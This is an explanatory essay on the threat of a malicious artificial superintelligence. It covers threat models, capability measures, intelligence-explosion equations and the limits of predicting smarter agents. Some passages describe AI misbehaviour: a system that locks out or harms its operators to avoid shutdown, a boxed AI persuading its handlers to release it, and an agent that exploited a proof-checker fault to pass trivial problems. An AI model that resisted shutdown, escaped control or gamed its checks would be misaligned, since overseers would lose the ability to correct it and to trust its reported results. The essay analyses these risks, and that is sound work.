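# Thinking about the threat of a malicious artificial superintelligence

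## Superintelligence, misalignment and malice

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that would far exceed human performance, including that of large groups of experts, on virtually all tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Much of the discussion concerns the danger that a machine able to out-plan any human institution could do enormous harm if it worked against people or acted without regard for them. "Malicious superintelligence" is a popular name for that danger, but it covers several quite different situations. People who argue about it often misunderstand each other because one is imagining a vengeful machine and the other a careless one.

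### The machine

An AI model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training. Developers adjust a very large set of numbers inside it, often billions, until its outputs fit a body of examples or score well on set tasks, rather than writing rules for its answers. A model that only answers questions is a tool, roughly like a calculator. An agent pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and registering the result. Engineers turn a model into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a web browser, and letting it repeat that cycle without a person approving each step.

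The idea of a machine that outdoes people at everything goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But Good wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough" to tell them how to control it, a condition that many retellings omit but a Gizmodo article includes.

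The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and most of its current form. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies the word to any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field people care about. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) gives a similar definition with clearer limits. The intellect could run on one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no individual could. He argues that they are too loosely integrated to count as intellects and do worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

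"Intelligence" has a narrow sense in this literature. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. It doesn't include kindness or good judgement about what is worth wanting. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grades performance in a given field from subhuman up to optimal, where optimal means that nothing could do better. In *Superintelligent*, he says that a superintelligence either beats all humans by a wide margin or performs optimally. Even a superintelligence can only draw against a careful child at noughts and crosses, because a draw is the best result available.

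Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is below superintelligence on this scale. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines it as a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. The paper measures superintelligence against large groups of experts, whereas Good used the cleverest individual. The group expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many things because existing models already are.

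Current AI is very strong but very uneven. In 2026 AI systems proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can become infinite in a finite time. AI systems also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculation, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. Genewein and colleagues also note that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and that it found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. Runs like these are still very expensive. The same group regards today's models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI, let alone superintelligence.

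### Four situations under one phrase

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with something else. This distinction helps separate four kinds of system that "malicious superintelligence" can refer to: an indifferent one, a hostile one, one that is malicious in the strict sense, and an obedient one used by people with bad intentions.

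An indifferent system harms people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the standard example, in which well-meaning programmers make a mistake in the goal and create a superintelligence whose only aim is to manufacture paperclips. It starts converting first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky made the same point to the economist Bryan Caplan, saying that the machine does not hate you, but your body contains atoms it could use. Caplan (2016) doubted Yudkowsky's wider case but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

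A hostile system acts against people as a means to its goals, for example to stop them from interfering. Suppose that a system's only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, and that it learns its operators are about to switch it off. It can't calculate digits once it is off, so it has a reason to lock the operators out or do something worse to them. Bostrom describes both the hostile and the indifferent case in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." A system can go from indifferent to hostile without any change in its goals. His pi calculator cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them once it expects more digits from destroying them. Whether a system is indifferent or hostile therefore depends partly on its circumstances, and trying to control an indifferent system by threatening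 to shut it down might make it hostile.

A malicious system pursues harm as a goal in itself. In films, it is usually a robot that becomes conscious, resents its makers and rebels. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, thought this possible but probably the least likely path to a dangerous machine. A more plausible example is an apocalyptic sect that trains a system to end human life. *Unethical Research* (2016), a paper on how someone might create a malevolent AI, points out that people could also give new goals to a finished superintelligence, so the sect would not have to build one from scratch.

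*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) ranks an AI made malevolent on purpose as the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against. People who set out to build a harmful machine are just as likely as anyone else to make ordinary mistakes, so the machine could do accidental harm as well as the harm they intended. That argument seems right about severity, but it gives no reason to think such AIs would be common, and groups that want everybody dead have presumably always been few and short of money.

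An obedient system carries out the wishes of whoever controls it, so any malice is the controller's. A ruler might use one to watch every citizen and break up opposition movements before they form. The controller need not hate humanity, since, according to *Unethical Research*, wanting to control some group or gain an advantage over a rival is motive enough. Bostrom had already counted a superintelligence that serves only its creators among the main risks. This case partly overlaps with the malicious one, because an obedient system ordered to kill does aim at killing while the order stands. But the ruler can withdraw the order, and other people can bargain with, frighten or depose the ruler. If harm is the system's own final goal, there is nobody whom others could pressure to call it off.

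The word AI researchers use most is misalignment, which does not match these distinctions exactly. A misaligned system has aims that differ from those its developers or users intended. The paperclip maker is misaligned, but the sect's machine is not, because it does what the sect built it to do. The ruler's machine is not misaligned either. The term is also ambiguous when developers and users intend different things. For example, a commercial model that helps a customer plan a crime follows its user's intentions but goes against its developer's. Getting machines to do what their makers intend would therefore solve the problem of the paperclip maker but leave the ruler better equipped.

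Other writers classify dangerous systems by how they became dangerous instead of by what they aim to do. Yampolskiy asks whether a system became dangerous before or after release, and whether the cause was someone's purpose, a mistake, the system's environment or its own development. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which started from this scheme to classify the causes of AI risks, gives the example of a person who uses a language model to write fake news for political gain. This danger is deliberate and arises after release, and the system is obedient in the terms above, though nowhere near superintelligent. But a system's aim often can't be inferred from its history. A mistake in training, for example, could leave a system indifferent to people or, less probably, set on hurting them.

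### What a threat model asks for

For dangers that involve an opponent, security analysts write a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and by which route. Its usual elements are intent, capability, access and vulnerability. Suppose a thief wants a painting in a museum (intent), knows how to take it off the wall without damage (capability) and works nights there as a cleaner (access), and the alarm does not cover the back stairs (vulnerability). If any of these is missing, the theft probably fails, so the museum can choose where to spend its money.

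This vocabulary was developed for human attackers and needs some adapting to fit a machine. In its risk lexicon, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) explains that an adversary may have intent without capability, while a threat has both. By that standard the paperclip maker is not a threat, because it doesn't intend to harm anyone. The lexicon's formal definition of a threat, as it appears in *Definitions*, a page from the US disaster-response agency FEMA, is wider and covers anything natural or man-made with the potential to harm life or property. An analysis of superintelligence should use the wider definition, because the narrower one excludes the case that worries many theorists most.

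DHS draws a related but more important distinction between adaptive risks, which come from people who change their behaviour in response to defences, and non-adaptive risks such as tornadoes. An indifferent superintelligence would bear no more malice than a tornado, but it would still be an adaptive risk, like terrorists, because it would plan around barriers.

In one of the lexicon's worked examples, guards fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1 and security equipment fails with probability 0.3, so the attack gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. An opponent who studies both defences will look for a method that defeats them together. The probability of getting past both could then be as high as 0.1, more than three times the estimate, even if neither defence is weaker on its own.

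Intent is the least known element in a threat model of a superintelligence. Analysts infer what human opponents want from their statements, their past conduct and the needs that all humans share. A superintelligence has no track record because nobody has built one, and Bostrom warns that an artificial intellect need not have humanlike motives.

The definition of superintelligence sets a minimum level of capability, since a system must outperform large groups of experts to qualify, but it leaves open how much of the physical world such a system could influence. An analyst who reads "superintelligent" as "able to do anything" has assumed an answer to that question. Genewein and colleagues, whose standard is about as demanding as any in use, insist that even a system meeting it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

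People decide, at least at first, which networks a system can reach, whose money it can spend and what machinery it can run. Those limits may not hold. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to a text connection might persuade its handlers to let it out.

Vulnerability is the factor that analysts can study best today, because the potential targets, such as hospitals, power grids and gullible people, already exist. But defenders mostly find the weaknesses that someone like themselves would think of exploiting, so their list may be accurate and still far too short to cover what a superintelligence could attack.

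### The worst outcome, and what follows

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people would be worse than anything in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. A permanent loss of prospects might be one even if everyone survived. Bostrom describes a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people judge desirable beforehand but that turns out to have permanently destroyed things essential to human flourishing. The ruler with the obedient machine could cause another catastrophe of this kind if the machine kept the regime in power for ever.

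Any of the four kinds of system could cause an existential catastrophe or much less harm. A malicious system, for example, might do only limited damage if its operators catch it in the first week.

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence use this concept, but Bostrom used it in the same paper to argue for going ahead. He expected someone to build superintelligence eventually if it was feasible, and thought it could then help remove other existential risks, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. He concluded that developing it as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to keep the total risk lowest. I. J. Good had reached a similar view decades earlier. Whether they were right depends on how dangerous the machine itself is, which we can't estimate from a threat model that lacks its most important entries.

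Three questions follow. Why is an agent more capable than any person hard to reason about, and what can we still predict about it? What could such a system do, and what would stand in its way? Which frameworks help us break the threat into parts and estimate it, or decide what to do while those estimates remain poor?

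## What "many times more capable" means and how such a gap could arise

A threat model of a superintelligence must state how far the system exceeds people, and writers often give a multiple, such as ten or a thousand times smarter. The multiple means nothing until somebody chooses a measure. A 10-kilogram stone is twice as heavy as a 5-kilogram one in any unit of weight. But a 20°C day has twice the temperature reading of a 10°C day only because of the scale, since in Fahrenheit the readings are 68 and 50. Intelligence is harder to compare than temperature because people disagree about what to measure as well as which scale to use. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that even if everyone accepted the same ranking of all AI systems, it would not determine which numbers to assign them.

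### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks far better, much as people think better than chimpanzees.

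Speed and the number of copies can be measured in multiples. A mind running at 100 times human speed gets through a year's thinking in under four days. But results don't grow by the same multiple. Someone who works for a hundred years may still miss a proof that a better mathematician sees in an afternoon. Extra copies also duplicate some of each other's work. Ord explains that economists usually assume, for this reason, that twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress.

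Most people use "smarter" to mean a higher quality of thinking, which can't be expressed as a multiple. Nobody can say how many times smarter a person is than a chimpanzee, and no number of chimpanzees working together could do algebra.

### Ratings and task lengths

Engineers usually quantify capability with test results, such as Elo ratings in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one in favor of the stronger player. Elo ratings are logarithms of underlying playing strength, so a program that climbs from 2,800 to 3,200 has improved by 14% in rating but tenfold in strength. Ord notes that researchers have described chess programs as improving only linearly, when their odds of beating a fixed opponent were growing exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, since the first refers to ratings and the second to odds.

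For general AI systems, the best-known measure of capability is the time horizon devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

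The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

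A time horizon also covers only the kinds of task in the test. Ord points out that a model which never failed at routine computer work would have an infinite time horizon, but might still be uncreative or slow to learn from few examples. METR has been trying to widen the tests. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single multiple would hide the fact that the models failed at designing evaluations while improving exponentially at coding.

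### The Legg–Hutter score and AIXI

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define intelligence for any agent, without relying on human tests. They describe it as an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and express this as a formula. An environment is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, and wins a dollar for a right answer. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. If they are strongly biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

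The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

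IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is one complicated environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. A crude program that only tallies which actions have worked would score higher.

AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, initially assigns simpler hypotheses higher probabilities, and updates these with each observation. Before each action, it considers all possible futures under every hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general.

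Even AIXI performs best only on average. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and hands one over each time the player says yes, but will shoot anyone who says yes in the 13th round. A clever player would keep saying yes to collect the money and be shot, while a less clever one might survive by happening to say no in that round.

The score puts all agents on one scale, but it doesn't make sense of claims that one agent is many times as intelligent as another. No agent can score above 1, so nothing could be ten times as intelligent as an agent that scored 0.2. The zero point is also odd, because an agent that acts at random scores above zero when some environments reward it whatever it does.

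There are objections to the score itself. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that it is hard to build a practical test from something computers can only approximate. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, to justify the weights. Another objection is that we may learn little about success in this world from an average over all computable ones. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, mention that criticism and don't use the score literally. They take from the score the idea that intelligence is a continuum with an upper end far beyond people, which seems about as much as the score can support.

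### DeepMind's standard, and how far above it

Genewein and colleagues offer a workable standard. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, when the experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, and the machine has perhaps a tenth of that time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from winning by first building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

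With 30,000 experts, this comes to 300,000 expert-years of work in a single year. In theory, 300,000 expert-level copies running at human speed could match that, as could 3,000 copies running at a hundred times human speed, if the work could be divided cleanly among them. Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of instances as one superintelligence, so a system could meet the standard even if no single mind in it would seem to us like a genius.

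They list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow as computers improve. AI systems can take in and produce information very quickly, and current ones already read several books in seconds. More computing power also lets them think faster, or along more lines at once. Their working memory can be vastly larger than a person's. They can move from one computer to another. They can copy themselves exactly, including their memories, so a developer who has trained one specialist can have a thousand the same day. They can also share what they learn directly, whereas people have to put it into words and hope others understand. Biology also has some advantages. Brains may be built on a more energy-efficient principle, and the slowness of human speech may have forced people to form compact, useful concepts.

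DeepMind's standard is only a minimum, and the systems that meet it could differ enormously in capability. Suppose that Elo ratings, as used in chess, described contests between an AI system and its human overseers. With a lead of 70 points, the system would score about 60%, and the overseers would win often. With a lead of 800 points, it would score 99%. The claim that a superintelligence could do serious damage requires only a modest lead, at least if the system gets many attempts. The claim that people could never catch it, contain it or bargain with it requires a lead closer to 800 points, which is an unstated assumption in many arguments. Ord similarly criticizes writers who assume that AI progress would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and who then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Progress might stall far below those limits. The lead could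 also vary by field, and might be vast in mathematics but slight in politics.

### Ten billion times the computing power

The very large multiples in this debate mostly come from computing. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends of the past decade: each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms need about a third as much computation for the same result. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10^10, so for every AI instance that can run today, there could be ten billion, more than the number of people on earth.

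The cost of a fixed workload falls more slowly, because spending more doesn't reduce it. Better hardware and algorithms alone cut the cost by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year, which the group rounds down to four. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $954 after ten.

Small errors in the yearly growth rate compound. If effective compute grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the ten-year factor would be about ten million, a thousand times smaller. The price of reaching a given test score has lately fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, faster than fourfold, though some of that drop reflects price competition between companies.

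Neither figure measures how many times more intelligent a system is. The $954 buys the same work that used to cost a billion dollars, at the same quality. That could matter a great deal, for instance if the work was finding security flaws, but the system is no smarter. The factor of ten billion measures effective compute, which is an input, and nobody knows how much capability it would add. Genewein and colleagues say that capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or that each fixed improvement might need another tenfold increase in it.

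How large a gap in capability appears depends heavily on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from past models that a tenfold increase in effective compute goes with about 15 more points on the index. Ten billion times the compute would then add roughly 150 points over the decade. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so the increase would equal a little over nine steps of that size. But the paper's equations measure capability as the exponential of the index, and on that scale the same machine would be 10^65 times more capable than today's. The estimated slope is not reliable that far beyond the data.

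### When growth feeds on itself

The compute estimate assumes that past trends simply continue. Good's intelligence explosion would break them, because better AI would speed up the research that produces better AI. Ord starts from the equation that economists commonly use for such a loop:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, k is a constant, and r determines how strongly present capability feeds back into growth. If r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. Between 0 and 1, it grows faster than that but slower than an exponential. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Above 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve reaches a vertical asymptote, meaning that A goes to infinity at a definite date. Here is how A develops if it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year:

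| r | After 0.5 years | After 0.9 years | After 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first few months, but after exactly one year the exponential has reached 2.72 and the curve for r = 2 has gone to infinity.

Ord also shows where a value of r might come from. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures its efficiency, so that doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In a standard economic model, r is then 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive if λ is larger than β. Ord notes that this is strictly an explosion of labour, since the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent.

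As far as Ord knows, nobody in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Something outside the model has to take effect before the date of the asymptote. Even so, he thinks the equation makes asymptotes look too easy to reach, for two reasons.

The first is that A^r is only one of many possible formulas. If growth follows A log A instead, capability grows faster than any exponential but remains finite on every date. Starting from 2, with k again equal to 1, it reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their numbers grew.

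His other, more important reason is that the equation assumes improvements feed back continuously, but in practice someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. If it is fixed at, say, six months, there are only eight trips in four years. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large. An asymptote requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for all those trips to fit.

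An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the difference. Suppose that AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make new chips, the doublings arrive after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. Computers are then 32 times faster after four years and get 16 times faster every year from then on, which is extremely fast but still exponential growth.

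Ord thinks something like this is the likelier course. Growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential once the time between generations could shrink no further, and level off as capability neared some ceiling. His argument seems sound, though he describes only the shape of the curve and gives no dates. Even if AI research sped up tenfold and never accelerated again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

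### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop already sustains itself, so that progress would keep accelerating without adding human researchers or computing power for training. That requires each trip round the loop to produce a gain at least as large as the one that started it. To test this, they multiply three quantities. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much one more point on the capabilities index adds to research effort. The third is how many points algorithmic progress adds, about 6.5 in the units they use. The product exceeds 1 only if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

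They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after models had gained 16 points, and a 9% gain compounded 16 times gives a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, in which case the true figure would be below 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the benefit per point appears to be rising. In November 2026, METR suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. That would be a large effect, but a one-off doubling isn't a self-sustaining acceleration.

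Ord treats a measurement above the 15% threshold as some evidence for an explosion and one below it as some evidence against. No measurement over a short stretch can settle the matter, because whether a curve reaches an asymptote depends on its whole future course.

An acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the skills that improve algorithms from the broader skills that matter in the rest of the economy. Only the first kind has to improve for the loop to run. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, concentrated in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. METR's failed evaluation designs are consistent with this. But a breakthrough in how AI learns could spread the gains to other fields.

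### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues discuss seven possible bottlenecks and what might counter each one, and they consider the outcome uncertain in every case. The most familiar bottleneck is a shortage of training data. Models are growing faster than the supply of good new text, which may run out later this decade. Developers can make up for some of the shortage with simulations, or by letting a model work on a problem for a long time and training its successor on the best results. But careless training on a model's own output makes the next model worse.

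Money, chips and energy could also run short, though revenue from AI and more efficient methods help offset this. Researchers also dispute whether a lack of computing power for experiments would slow progress. AI labour could become abundant, but if every new idea needs a large trial run, the extra researchers will have to wait for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on whether more thinking can substitute for more computing. They tried to estimate this from how AI companies had responded to changing prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

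Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that training more human researchers is slow and expensive, but if effective compute grew tenfold a year, 18 times as many artificial researchers could be run at the same cost after about 15 months. This reply is strong for the thinking part of research but much weaker for experiments, which often can't be hurried.

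Progress can also stall when AI helps with only part of the job. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, cutting one process's use to zero only doubles the overall efficiency. Any further gains must come from the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, which would look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

Two further bottlenecks concern the present kind of AI. Large neural networks may not be enough, and progress would then require a new approach, which AI might help to find. Or AI systems may be unable to form new concepts because they learn from human ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained only on writings from before Newton, and doubt that it would arrive at relativity. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't show that AI can form new concepts, since people had already stated the problems.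 But even systems with that weakness might outdo human institutions by working in large groups.

The evaluation problem may be the most awkward, because it gets worse as the systems improve. An AI system can improve itself only if a person or program can tell better results from worse ones, and people can't easily grade work they don't understand. In one experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a fault in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. A self-improvement process that optimised for a faulty test could likewise produce high scores without much real capability. Some of the other agents in the experiment objected and tried to alert the organisers, so AI systems might help to check each other, though nobody has shown that this would work for systems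 well beyond human level.

Governments, companies or the public could also decide to slow AI development. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But competition between companies and between countries creates pressure to speed up.

### Less warning, wider gaps

If r is 2 and capability starts at 1, as in the table above, it takes almost 11 months to reach 10, another 33 days to reach 100, and about three more days to reach 1,000. With r = 1, each of those steps would take 2.3 years. A two-month safety test would be useful early on the fast curve but pointless near the end, and laws, courts and regulators change slowly even in stable times. Ord adds that large jumps between successive models would deprive society of the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

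By the same arithmetic, a small lead in time can become a large lead in capability. Suppose two companies are on the same path, one about five weeks behind the other. If growth is exponential, the leader is always about 10% more capable. If r is 2, the leader is twice as capable as its rival after 0.9 years and 11 times as capable after 0.99 years, though it is still only about five weeks ahead. In practice, the rival might copy or steal the leader's methods, or the leader might hit a bottleneck, before the gap grows that large.

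A lower limit on generation time, the interval between one system and its successor, would soften both effects. The length of that interval matters a great deal to anyone who has to check each system before it builds the next, but outsiders mostly don't know it. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report it.

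## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

Anyone who studies the threat has to make forecasts about something that thinks better than they do. Novelists ran into this problem before AI researchers did. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, opens with an account by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, as a sequel to an earlier one, but never did. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A writer can spend a month on a reply that a brilliant character gives in a second, but the writer still has to be able to think of it.

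In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extended the difficulty from fiction to the real future. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

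If Vinge's wall were completely opaque, a threat model of a superintelligence would be useless. Vinge made a more modest claim in a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, saying only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hal Finney, another participant, questioned the popular comparison in which people would understand such minds no better than insects understand people. Butterflies have no idea why anyone would want to catch them, but they avoid large animals, and this often works. Lice and cockroaches thrive by living off people. An insect can therefore predict a few aspects of human behaviour that matter to it without understanding the rest, though a cockroach cannot predict insecticide.

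### Why nobody can predict every move

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you could play as well as it does by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. Deep Blue's programmers had to give up foreseeing its moves to build a program that could beat them.

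In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy adds that the proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction, so people could still make statistical guesses that beat chance.

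The proof needs a qualification. A reader of the Arbital entry pointed out that someone with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and predict every move correctly. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working at one position a second would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. The principle is therefore about what people can predict in the time available and without a machine's help. A second copy of Deep Blue could easily predict the first one's moves, but people would need some reason to trust a second superintelligence before using it this way.

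Someone can also predict a choice without seeing that it is a good one. In a discussion of *more on predicting agents*, a commenter imagines Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict exactly what the other will do, and each thinks the other is making a mistake. Bob could do as well as Alice by copying her, but he has no reason to try. Yampolskiy overlooks this when he infers "as smart" from "could make the same decisions". It matters less in chess, where players soon learn from the results whose moves are worth copying.

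### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital shows that someone who can't predict a player's moves can still predict some things that depend on them.

Suppose you are playing Deep Blue. It has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5%. This forecast isn't much use, but it is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events you label 5% happen 5% of the time. This is guaranteed because exactly one of the 20 moves will happen.

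Suppose your opponent is instead RandomBlue, a program that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have given Deep Blue's moves in the same position. Here, it plays each of the 20 moves with a probability of 5%. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs on every turn. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue picks moves without evaluating them.

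The two forecasts of the result differ because you know how Deep Blue chooses its moves, and your move probabilities don't reflect that. If a player has 20 legal moves on each of 40 turns and you give each move a 5% chance, any particular series of its moves has a chance of about one in 10^52. For RandomBlue, there is nothing more to know, and most of those series lose. Deep Blue searches ahead and plays the move it rates as most likely to win, so you can expect one of the winning series, although you can't tell which. To use that knowledge to improve your move forecasts, you would have to work out which moves win, and you don't have the computing power.

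Someone who knew every logical consequence of the rules of chess and of Deep Blue's program, an imaginary ability that philosophers call logical omniscience, could predict Deep Blue's moves as confidently as the game's outcome. For the rest of us, the more capable we think an agent is, the less sure we are of its next action and the surer we are of the final result. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty.

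A surprising move also means opposite things depending on which of the two players makes it. If you give every move a 5% chance, no move is more surprising than another, so suppose you know a little chess. You give 40% to an obvious capture and 1% to a move that leaves your opponent's queen undefended. If your opponent is RandomBlue and it leaves the queen undefended, this is good news. It has randomly picked a move that you rightly thought was bad, and you can take the queen.

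The same move is bad news if Deep Blue plays it. Deep Blue scored its legal moves and played the one with the highest score, so it rated the queen move above the capture and the other 18 moves. The capture may have been worse than it looked, but that wouldn't explain why the queen move beat everything else. The most likely explanation is that the queen move is much better than you can see, and your chances of winning are lower than you thought.

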